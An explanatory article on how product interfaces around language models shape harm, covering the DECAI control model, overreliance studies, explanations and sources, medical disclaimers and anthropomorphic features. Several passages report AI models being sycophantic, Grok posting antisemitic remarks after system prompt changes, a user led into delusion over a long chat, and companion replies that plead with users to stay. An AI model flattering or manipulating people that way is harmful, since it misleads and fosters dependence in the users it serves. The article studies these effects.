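# How interface design shapes the effects of AI model behaviour, and what product engineers are responsible for

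## What lies between a model and its user

A large language model takes in text and returns text. Almost everyone uses one through a product, such as a chat window, a voice assistant, a summary at the top of a search page, a notification, or a screen where an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools as well as answering) asks for permission to act. The interface is everything through which a person gives the model input and receives its output, including defaults and notifications. Product engineers build the application around the model, and they are mostly not the people who trained it.

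European law makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission similarly reasons in its guidance on AI agents that an agent will typically count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

Research on harm has concentrated on the model. Safety benchmarks test whether a model avoids undesirable content, and auditors change a system's inputs and observe its outputs. Neither method examines the interface in which most people read those outputs. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) aims to fill this gap.

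### One answer, out and back

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chat assistant in its app, built on a model it rents from an AI developer. A customer asks the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets.

The app puts a system prompt in front of her question before sending it to the model. This prompt contains standing instructions that she never sees, such as "answer briefly". The app may also attach a leaflet from the chain's database. The model then produces its raw output, which might be six sentences with formatting marks in them. The fourth sentence warns that ibuprofen can weaken some blood pressure medicines.

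The app then runs those sentences through a filter for banned content. Code turns the formatting marks into bold type, and a template adds the label "Health assistant". Because phone screens are small, the app displays three sentences and hides the rest behind "Show more". The model's answer was correct, but the presented output, which is what the customer sees, doesn't include the warning unless she taps "Show more".

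She might then ask a follow-up question, tap the thumbs-up, or take a tablet. The app records the first two but not the third. It logs her thumbs-up as approval of all six sentences, although she read only three. That log can affect the next reply in the same chat and, if it reaches the developer, later training.

| Decision | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|
| What the model tends to write, how readily it hedges or refuses | Model trainers at the AI developer |
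| Choice of model, system prompt, attached documents, filters | Product engineers, often with product managers |
| Layout, the fold, wording of labels and buttons | Designers |
| Code that displays the answer, list of events the app logs | Product engineers |
| Defaults, release dates, the numbers that count as success | Product managers |
| Whether logs go back into training | Managers at both companies |

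This is the ordinary division of labour in software firms, and nobody seems to have measured how well it holds for AI products. Job titles are a weak guide. The 19 people interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) all worked with existing models through prompting and product integration, but they included six research professionals, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketers. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), with only five interviews, found a similar mix of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and AI researchers behind products such as banking chatbots. The researchers chose these small samples for variety, so they can't show the proportions in the industry. They do suggest that "product engineer" is better understood as a kind of work than as a title, so a designer who rewrites the system prompt is doing product engineering.

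### How far results drift from raw output

Two experiments illustrate how much can go wrong even when a model can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search.

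When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 66% to 73% of cases. The participants themselves afterwards listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. Participants were also poor at sorting the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants finally listed. All three models date from 2024, and a current one may well ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also didn't compare interfaces, so their results show how much design could matter, but not that a better design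 would have closed the gap.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, into conversations between people and a chatbot. Working alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they first had to try the question themselves. People left out parts of the question, which reduced the stronger model's advantage, and they caught some of the weaker model's mistakes. Requiring people to try first is a form of friction, a deliberate step that slows a person down before they accept, send or approve something. The difference between 9 and 5 points is too small to rely on, but a product team could make this kind of change in an afternoon.

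The format of the test mattered too. When the benchmark required the model to reply with a single letter, its scores differed from the accuracy of people using that model by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model write freely, as it would in a product, the difference fell to 10 points. Both experiments cover short tasks. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that current evaluations systematically miss the harms of sustained use.

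### The DECAI model

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia formalise the whole circuit as Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI), using control systems theory, the study of devices that regulate something by measuring it. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, which determines the action, and the heater is the actuator, which carries it out. The room's temperature is the process being regulated, and a thermometer is the sensor, which sends readings back to the thermostat. In DECAI, the AI system is the controller and the user takes the place of the room. The interface is both the actuator, which presents output to the user, and the sensor, which collects the user's input.

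The first equation covers the way out:

$$O_{\text{actuated}} = f_O(O, A(d_1))$$

Here $O$ is the raw output, $O_{\text{actuated}}$ is the presented output, and $f_O$ stands for everything the application does to turn $O$ into $O_{\text{actuated}}$. $d_1$ is one or more design features at the point of display. $A(d_1)$ is the affordance of $d_1$, meaning what it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses. In the pharmacy app, $d_1$ is the fold, and its affordance is to discourage users from reading the warning.

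The way back has the same form:

$$I_{\text{sensed}} = f_I(I, A(d_2))$$

$I$ is the user's input, $d_2$ is a design feature at the point of collection, $A(d_2)$ is that feature's affordance, $f_I$ is the process of collection, and $I_{\text{sensed}}$ is what the system records. Ibrahim and colleagues use TikTok as an example. When they wrote, its "not interested" button was behind the share menu or a long press, so they hypothesise that most young users never find it and that the system counts their silent viewing as interest.

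The third equation closes the loop:

$$O(t+1) = f_{\text{AI}}(O(t), \alpha \cdot I_{\text{sensed}}(t))$$

Here $t$ counts the cycles, $O(t)$ is the latest output and $O(t+1)$ is the next one. $f_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI system's rule for getting from $O(t)$ to $O(t+1)$, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the recorded input carries. When $\alpha$ is zero, nothing the user does changes the next output. For a chatbot, the multiplication is only notation for more or less influence, since a sentence can't literally be multiplied by a number. A chat product arguably runs two such loops at once, a fast one in which each message steers the next reply and a slow one through training, in which one person's thumbs-up has very little effect.

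DECAI has no equation that maps the presented output to the user's reaction. That step depends on the user's conditions, $C(\text{user})$: cognitive ability, technical proficiency, knowledge of the subject, context of use and emotional state. An evaluator has to form a hypothesis about the reaction and then test it. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose that human-like cues such as a profile picture and a typing indicator lead people to disclose more and check less.

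DECAI is a conceptual model for producing such hypotheses. No experiment has validated the model itself, and its designers recommend online experiments and long-term studies of users. The loop is probably its least supported part, since only about a quarter of the 27 relevant articles in the designers' review of earlier work touched on long-term effects, and those only briefly. The designers also assume that the system's goal is to reduce harm to the user. That is a sensible assumption for an evaluator, but a company may be aiming to increase time spent or sales, and the equations would look the same.

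### Affordances, in one button

Those equations depend mostly on $A(d)$. The psychologist JJ Gibson introduced the word "affordance" in 1979 for the relation between an organism and its surroundings, and Don Norman later brought it into design. In *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis tells Laddapong (2021) that the older usage tended to be binary, so that a thing either affords an action or doesn't. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) replaced this with six verbs, which DECAI treats as a scale of force. The verbs are shorthand for how easy or hard a design makes an action.

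Suppose the pharmacy app has a button marked "Ask a pharmacist". The same button can take six forms:

- **Demand:** the app withholds advice on doses until the customer has pressed it.
- **Encourage:** it sits in a strong colour right under the answer and sends the question on with one tap.
- **Request:** a line of text suggests pressing it, and the customer can easily scroll past.
- **Allow:** it is one plain icon in a row with "Copy" and "Share".
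- **Discourage:** it is two menus down and opens a long form.
- **Refuse:** it is grey and dead outside shop hours.

The force of an interface feature also depends on who is using it. Davis names three conditions: what people know about a technology's functions, how skilled they are at operating it, and how much social support they have in using it. A sighted customer can use an icon without a text label, but one who relies on a screen reader may not be able to.

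DECAI lacks a distinction that Davis made in her first version, a 2015 post on The Society Pages. That version had only four verbs, sorted into pairs. Requests and demands start with the artefact, while allowing and encouraging respond to something the user already wants to do. A single scale hides that difference, which matters for testing because a trial that recruits people who already want a pharmacist would show nothing about customers who had never thought of it.

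### Intended and unintended behaviour

Developers intend some of a model's behaviour, such as a polite tone or a warning about drug interactions. Unintended model behaviour includes inventing facts and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on users' ratings can strengthen sycophancy.

Unintended behaviour can also start in the product. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying language model. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI held responsible, including instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, reply "just like a human"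 and keep things engaging. These lines seem intended to make the bot livelier. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the team attributes the episode to a code update on 7 July that made Grok depart from its "intended behavior". This is xAI's account of its own failure, and a model with different training might not have behaved this way under the same prompt. But if the account is right, a few lines of product text were enough to bring out the behaviour without retraining the model.

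An interface can make both intended and unintended behaviour better or worse. The pharmacy app's layout spoils an intended behaviour by hiding below the fold a warning that the trainers taught the model to give. A "sponsored" label can weaken the effect of another intended behaviour, a recommendation that serves the seller. Unintended behaviour gets worse when the design gives it authority, as when an invented fact appears under the heading "Health assistant". The wording around a model can also change how people deal with it, even when the model stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that an AI system had good, evil or neutral motives, which changed how they saw and used it.

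Designers have also tried to use the interface to soften the effects of model behaviour. In a field study with 45 chatbot users, *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people during a chat about overconfidence, sycophancy and manipulative language. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) goes further and recommends task-specific tools without any conversation, arguing that these avoid the harms of conversational interfaces entirely. Such tools would remove the typing indicator and the false intimacy, but a dosage calculator could still show a wrong number.

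Ibrahim and colleagues count a design as harmful if its effects are bad, whatever the designer intended, partly because intentions are hard to establish. That rule is workable for measuring harm, but intentions may well matter to the separate moral question of blame.

### A simple account of harm

It helps to have a way of keeping track of which part of a product changes what. The following is a bookkeeping device made for this text, with no standing as an empirical law:

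$$\text{harm} = N \times b \times r \times s$$

$N$ is the number of outputs shown to people, $b$ the share of them that are bad, $r$ the share of bad outputs that people act on, and $s$ the average damage each time someone acts on one.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant shows 1,000,000 answers, of which 1%, or 10,000, are bad. If people act on 30% of the bad answers, 3,000 do damage. An interface change that lowers that share to 10% would reduce the number to 1,000 without making the model any more reliable. To get the same reduction by retraining, with people still acting on 30% of bad answers, the developer would have to cut the share of bad answers from 1% to a third of 1%.

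Model trainers and the product engineers who write system prompts and filters mostly work on $b$. Placement and notifications change $N$. Labels, folds and friction change $r$, and an undo button or a spending limit lowers $s$. Bean and colleagues' results for $r$ are discouraging when the design gives people no help, since participants' lists were barely more accurate than the raw suggestions.

The factors are not independent, so the arithmetic can mislead. Suppose the developer halves $b$ to 0.5%, but users notice that the assistant is right more often and stop checking its answers. If $r$ rises from 30% to 60% as a result, the count of damaging answers is 3,000 again. An average for $s$ can also hide one death among thousands of trivial errors, and an average for $r$ can hide the few users who act on everything. The formula leaves out benefits as well. A warning that deters people from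 using bad answers may also deter them from using good ones, and a product team could reduce $r$ to zero by building something nobody trusts. Harms that build up over months of conversation, such as dependence, don't divide neatly into single bad outputs.

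## How the display of an answer changes whether people believe it

The pharmacy app could print "This may be wrong" in red above every reply. Because that could put customers off good answers as well as bad ones, a product team has to measure both mistakes:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers shown}}$$

$$\text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers shown}}$$

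The overreliance rate is the $r$ of the harm formula, applied to answers that are plainly right or wrong. Both rates describe what people do, which can differ from what they feel. Someone short of time, for example, may act on an answer she doubts. For this reason, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust.

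Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and a team tries three displays. The numbers are invented.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76 | 16 | 5% | 80% | 80 |
| Same warning on every answer | 60 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 70 |
| Cue on doubtful answers only | 74 | 6 | 7.5% | 30% | 88 |

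With the plain display, people accept 76 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones. The blanket warning reduces overreliance by 30 percentage points, but people make 10 fewer correct decisions overall because they reject 16 more right answers and only 6 more wrong ones.

The last column assumes that rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong decision, and that rejecting a wrong answer always leads to a correct one. That is true of a yes-or-no question but less true in the pharmacy case, where a customer who distrusts the app may phone a pharmacist and get the right advice anyway.

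The column also counts every mistake equally. If acting on a wrong answer does $k$ times as much damage as rejecting a right one, total damage is $16k + 4$ with the plain display and $10k + 20$ with the blanket warning. The warning therefore reduces total damage once $k$ exceeds about 2.7, which seems likely for advice on drug doses. The targeted cue does less damage than the blanket warning at any value of $k$, provided somebody can build a cue that finds the doubtful answers.

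### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people reacted to right and wrong answers under four displays. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply, prepared in advance, from a fictional model called Theta. The replies varied in whether the answer was right, whether they included a paragraph of explanation, and whether they included three clickable links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants got no feedback during the experiment on their own accuracy or Theta's.

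| Display | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.8% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| With sources | 26.6% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| With both | 20.1% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation lowered participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%, but their confidence rose by half a point. Their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

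Sources did better, reducing both kinds of mistake when there was no explanation, but they too made people more confident in wrong answers.

The overreliance rates are very high partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people in a pilot had done worse than chance, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer already. Simple agreement can't distinguish a person who followed Theta from one who would have given the same answer alone. In their review of overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues describe an alternative called the switch fraction, which requires asking people for their own answer first and measures how often they abandon it for the AI's. The comparison between displays is more reliable than the absolute rates, because the study randomly assigned which question each participant saw in which format.

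The best display also depends on how often the model is right. When Theta was right half the time, people made correct decisions 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If people reacted the same way to a model that is right 80% of the time, explanations alone would do slightly better than sources alone, at 66.0% against 65.1%, and the two together would reach 68.5%. Explanations alone would overtake sources alone when the model is right about 75% of the time. These projections are calculated only from Kim and colleagues' averages, and people might well react differently to a better model. Still, they suggest that a team that replaces its model should test the display again.

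### Links that few people open

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any. Even those who opened links were wrong more often than right, although the links were relevant and mostly accurate. Participants also chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more accurate because they were more careful people.

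Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. *Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in users' preferences among answers from models that search the web. It used a regression to estimate how much each kind of citation adds to an answer's appeal. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users apparently preferred answers with more citations, with little regard for the content of those citations.

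These figures limit Kim and colleagues' result but don't contradict it, because people can prefer an answer without acting on it. Kim and colleagues used good sources, and they mention an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Irrelevant links would probably have the same effect on credibility while giving careful readers nothing to check against. Kim and colleagues also tested only a list of web addresses at the end of the reply. An app could instead put the supporting sentence from the source next to the claim, so readers could check it in a few seconds, but that design needs its own experiment.

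### Visible reasoning

Some chat products display a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment are related, but they give reasons why an answer is supposed to be correct and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

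This should worry anyone who plans to show reasoning as a safeguard, expecting readers to notice faulty steps. In this experiment the average reader of a wrong explanation missed the error and became more confident. A longer reasoning trace might be even more persuasive, or it might contain more errors for a reader to catch. Kim and colleagues point out that a contradiction may have little effect when the text is long, complex or technical, and many reasoning traces are all three. The explanations they tested were very easy to check by comparison, since each was a single paragraph of at most 180 words on general knowledge.

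### Cues of doubt

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

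This happens to resemble the targeted cue in the invented example, because the contradictions appeared only on wrong answers, though on just three of the 12. Even then, overreliance fell by less than 14 points, while the example assumed a fall of 50. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because the three questions with contradictions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Designers can also signal doubt by highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer or adding words such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments with both methods and conclude that only some signals help people rely on a model appropriately. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, readers tend to take a statement without such a signal as confident. Training may make this worse, because models learn from the judgements of human raters, who often prefer confident-sounding answers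 whether or not they are correct. One participant in Bean and colleagues' medical study explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The difficult part is choosing which answers should carry a warning. If an app attached 30 warnings at random to the 100 answers in the example, about 24 would land on right answers and 6 on wrong ones. Users would learn no more from these than from a warning on every answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that computing a language model's uncertainty reliably is still an open problem. No choice of colour or icon can make an uninformative warning useful. Product engineers may sometimes have a better signal than the model's own. For example, the pharmacy app could compare each reply with the leaflet in its database and mark any claim about a drug interaction that the leaflet doesn't support.

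### Disclaimers, and where they went

A general disclaimer is the easiest warning to add. In medicine it is usually "I am an AI and not a doctor", which concerns the quality of the answer, unlike a reminder that the user is talking to a machine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 medical questions three times and searched the answers for statements that the model isn't a medical professional. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

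The decline is less smooth than it appears from those averages. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The paper also reports a fall for medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The second number is hard to reconcile with the paper's result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, which gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays.

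Models added disclaimers to 2.5% of answers about medicines and drug interactions across all years, the lowest rate of any category. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of those answers, so the pharmacy customer would hardly ever have got one.

Models still advise people to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues didn't count as a disclaimer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent descriptions of mental health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. By their count, 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, and 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The 85% may be somewhat high, because a language model did the counting, and in a sample where it found such advice in 85% of answers, human coders found it in 74%. Twenty-one of the models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of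 their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

These rates depend on the questions asked and on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health. Flathers and colleagues tested a model of the same name and found them in 12% of its answers to people describing their own symptoms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5, and in 28% of answers about images. Disclaimers in medical answers have become rare only in some models and for some kinds of question.

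Sharma and colleagues and Flathers and colleagues also queried the models through an API, the direct connection that developers use, so they measured raw output. Such audits would miss a permanent line that a product can add under the chat box, or a system prompt that tells the model to leave disclaimers out. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) addresses this by putting the same 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 through the API, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, because instructions, tools and safeguards may differ between them.

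None of this establishes that disclaimers protect anyone. To do so, they would have to appear more often on bad answers, or at least make readers check. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined the first possibility using ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, adds that AI systems attach the same standard wording to many types of response, and warns that a static notice may protect people poorly when the stakes are high.

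A disclaimer of this kind is the blanket warning from the example, and repetition may weaken it. Sharma and colleagues want one on every medical answer, but they also want it to adapt to how serious the question is and how likely the reader is to misunderstand. Adapting the disclaimer is probably more valuable than showing it on every answer, but it is also much harder to do.

### Making people think first

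Ibrahim and colleagues recommend friction, such as an extra click at a critical point, but their review gives no effect sizes. AI agents' approval prompts rely on the same idea. In ChatBench, making people attempt each question before consulting the chatbot changed the gap between a strong and a weak model by only four points.

Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much time checking adds. Participants who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on a question, against 1.08 minutes for those who saw sources but didn't open any. Their accuracy was 6.9 points higher when Theta was right and 12.8 points higher when it was wrong. If an app made everyone open a source for all 100 answers in the invented example, and if opening it caused the whole difference, people would make about eight more correct decisions. They would also spend about 103 more minutes, or roughly 13 minutes for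 each additional correct decision.

That estimate probably overstates the benefit of friction, because people who choose to open a link are likely to read it more carefully than people who must open it to make a button work. Thirteen minutes is far too much for a question about Brazil's population but very little for a dangerous combination of medicines. It makes sense to save friction for answers where a mistake would be serious, and an app can often identify these from the question alone. The pharmacy app can flag a question about ibuprofen as needing care without determining whether its reply is correct.

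### What an interface could recover in medicine

The randomised study by Bean and colleagues is the best available evidence on what happens when members of the public use a capable model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, and Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each of the four groups between August and October 2024. Participants with a chatbot could send as many messages as they liked and didn't know which model they were using.

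The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. The models alone chose it in 56.3% of cases on average, and participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using them did so in under 34.5%. About 26 points of this drop occur before the model mentions a relevant condition, and at least 34 occur afterwards. These figures are approximate because some participants may have named a condition that their chatbot never mentioned.

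The earlier loss comes mainly from what people tell the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Tests give the model a case that someone has already organised, whereas a patient starts with a few symptoms and doesn't know which of them matter. Doctors close that gap by asking questions. The paper cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. In Bean and colleagues' close reading of 30 conversations, seven of the 16 people who began with incomplete information supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

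An app could put a short set of questions before the chat, or instruct the model to ask them, but it is uncertain how much either would help. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compare a structured questionnaire with a conversational interface built on the same reasoning engine, and say it is unclear how the format affects the information collected. Several of them list an affiliation with Infermedica, which sells such tools.

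Display could help most with the later loss. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants listed 1.33. A suggestion made in the second reply can scroll out of sight by the fifth. An app could keep a running list of possible conditions beside the chat, or have the model reread the whole conversation at the end and state its advice once. If that worked perfectly and nothing else changed, the share of people naming a relevant condition would double to about 69%, the rate at which the chatbots mentioned one. No real display would get everyone to take the right suggestion, especially when only about a third of the suggestions were correct.

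Changing the display also can't correct bad advice, and a clearer layout would make dangerous advice clearer too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

There is much less room to improve the decision that matters most, the choice of a course of action. Even an interface that conveyed the models' output perfectly would have raised participants' accuracy only to the models' own 56.3%, about 12 points above what they achieved, and more than four in ten decisions would still have been wrong.

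Such designs may help simulated users, who are cheaper to test on, but do nothing for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o in the patient's role, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. But across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. Even the real participants were acting out written cases, without the fear or pain that might change how someone reads a screen.

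### Whether better models make display unimportant

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and in some products that alone will reduce the number of wrong answers people accept. If people accept 16 of a model's 20 wrong answers, and a better model gives only 10 wrong answers, they can't accept more than 10 even if they all stop checking. A more accurate model is therefore almost certain to help where overreliance is already high.

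If a better model's reputation leads people to check its answers less, the main risk is to those who check carefully now, many of them professionals. Suppose a pharmacist accepts only 2 of a weaker model's 20 wrong answers. If the better model gives 10 wrong answers and she accepts more than 2 of them, she is worse off.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that mistakes also become harder to detect as output gets more convincing. They don't measure this, but other evidence points the same way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the only cue to doubt an answer was self-contradiction, which a better model would presumably produce less often. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on medical images, the more accurate models added fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom*, an essay on Stanford Law School's website, makes the broader claim, without data,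 that as a chatbot performs well and people trust it more, any failure that nobody tested for has wider effects. People bring the chatbot more questions and more serious ones, so in the harm formula $N$ and $s$ rise along with $r$.

A model that scores better when tested alone does not reliably do better with users. Given the full scenarios, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases and Command R+ in 90.8%. In conversation with participants, Llama 3 did so in 67.0% of cases and Command R+ in 73.2%, although the margins of error overlap. On some topics, the models scored over 80% on medical exam questions, while the people using them got fewer than 20% of the matching scenarios right.

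Underreliance matters more as models improve, because nearly every answer people reject from a very accurate model is correct. If a model were right 98% of the time and people reacted to it as they did to Theta, they would make correct decisions 66% of the time when shown only an answer, and 79% of the time when also shown an explanation and sources. Real users would probably learn to accept more of the model's answers, which would narrow this difference but leave them less prepared for the 2% that are wrong.

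## How voice, memory and reminders shape long conversations

Overreliance and underreliance rates count each answer separately. That suits a single question about ibuprofen, but not someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for months, because each reply can be acceptable while the replies together build an attachment or a false belief. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) mention a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*).

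In an invented example, a man thinks there is a 5% chance that his neighbours are watching him. He keeps mentioning it to a chatbot, and each mildly sympathetic reply multiplies the odds he gives the idea by 1.1. After $n$ replies his odds are:

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times 1.1^n$$

The first reply raises his confidence from 5% to about 5.5%, and after 60 replies it is 94%. A reviewer who read each reply separately would pass all 60, so the share of bad outputs, $b$, would be zero, and the formula $N \times b \times r \times s$ would give zero harm.

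Real people don't revise their beliefs so mechanically, and friends challenge those beliefs. If a sceptical friend halves the man's odds after every ten replies, he ends up at 20% instead of 94%. A chatbot that takes up the evenings he used to spend with that friend would therefore do more damage than its replies alone would.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of harm comes from how a relationship develops over time, and that a warm reply and a cool, practical one can do identical damage if both are available without limit. This probably understates the importance of tone, which affects attachment in experiments, but it explains why a filter that checks one reply at a time will miss the problem. For long conversations, it makes more sense to measure the share of users who are worse off after some months than to count replies. That measurement requires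 a comparison group, because lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place.

### Features that make software seem like company

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphic design as the deliberate addition of human-like cues, such as names, voices, faces and first-person speech. It distinguishes this from anthropomorphism, the user's tendency to attribute human qualities to things.

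Suppose the pharmacy chain renames its "Health assistant" Rosa and adds the usual features of a companion app.

| Feature | What the product does | What the model does | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and avatar | Puts "Rosa" and a face on every reply | Keeps up one personality | Separate outputs seem to come from one acquaintance |
| First-person speech | Instructs the model to write as Rosa | Writes "I was worried about you" | The customer responds as if to someone's feelings |
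| Typing indicator | Displays blinking dots | Takes a few seconds to compute | The wait looks like a person composing a reply |
| Voice | Reads the reply aloud in a chosen tone | Writes short, conversational sentences | Tone adds warmth that the words lack |
| Persistent memory | Stores a profile and attaches it to later prompts | Brings up old details and adapts to them | The customer feels known, and the advice may become more agreeable |
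| Notifications | Chooses when the phone buzzes | Writes a personal message | The product starts conversations, as a friend would |
| Replies to goodbyes | Sets how Rosa behaves when people leave | Writes a plea or a teaser | Leaving starts to feel rude |

The same feature can serve very different purposes depending on the message. "Time for your blood pressure tablet" is a useful notification at nine in the evening, while "I missed you today" at the same hour is mainly meant to bring the customer back.

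*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that chat products borrow the look of messaging apps, so people write to a model the way they text their friends. It also argues that text appearing word by word suggests speech, and that blinking dots make computation look like reflection. This is a design argument, and the paper didn't measure how much each cue matters. Some cues also have a practical purpose. For example, models generate text piece by piece, and displaying it straight away lets people start reading sooner. The paper suggests filling the wait with animations that show something of how the model produces its answer.

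### The voice trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to hold open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use, and detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

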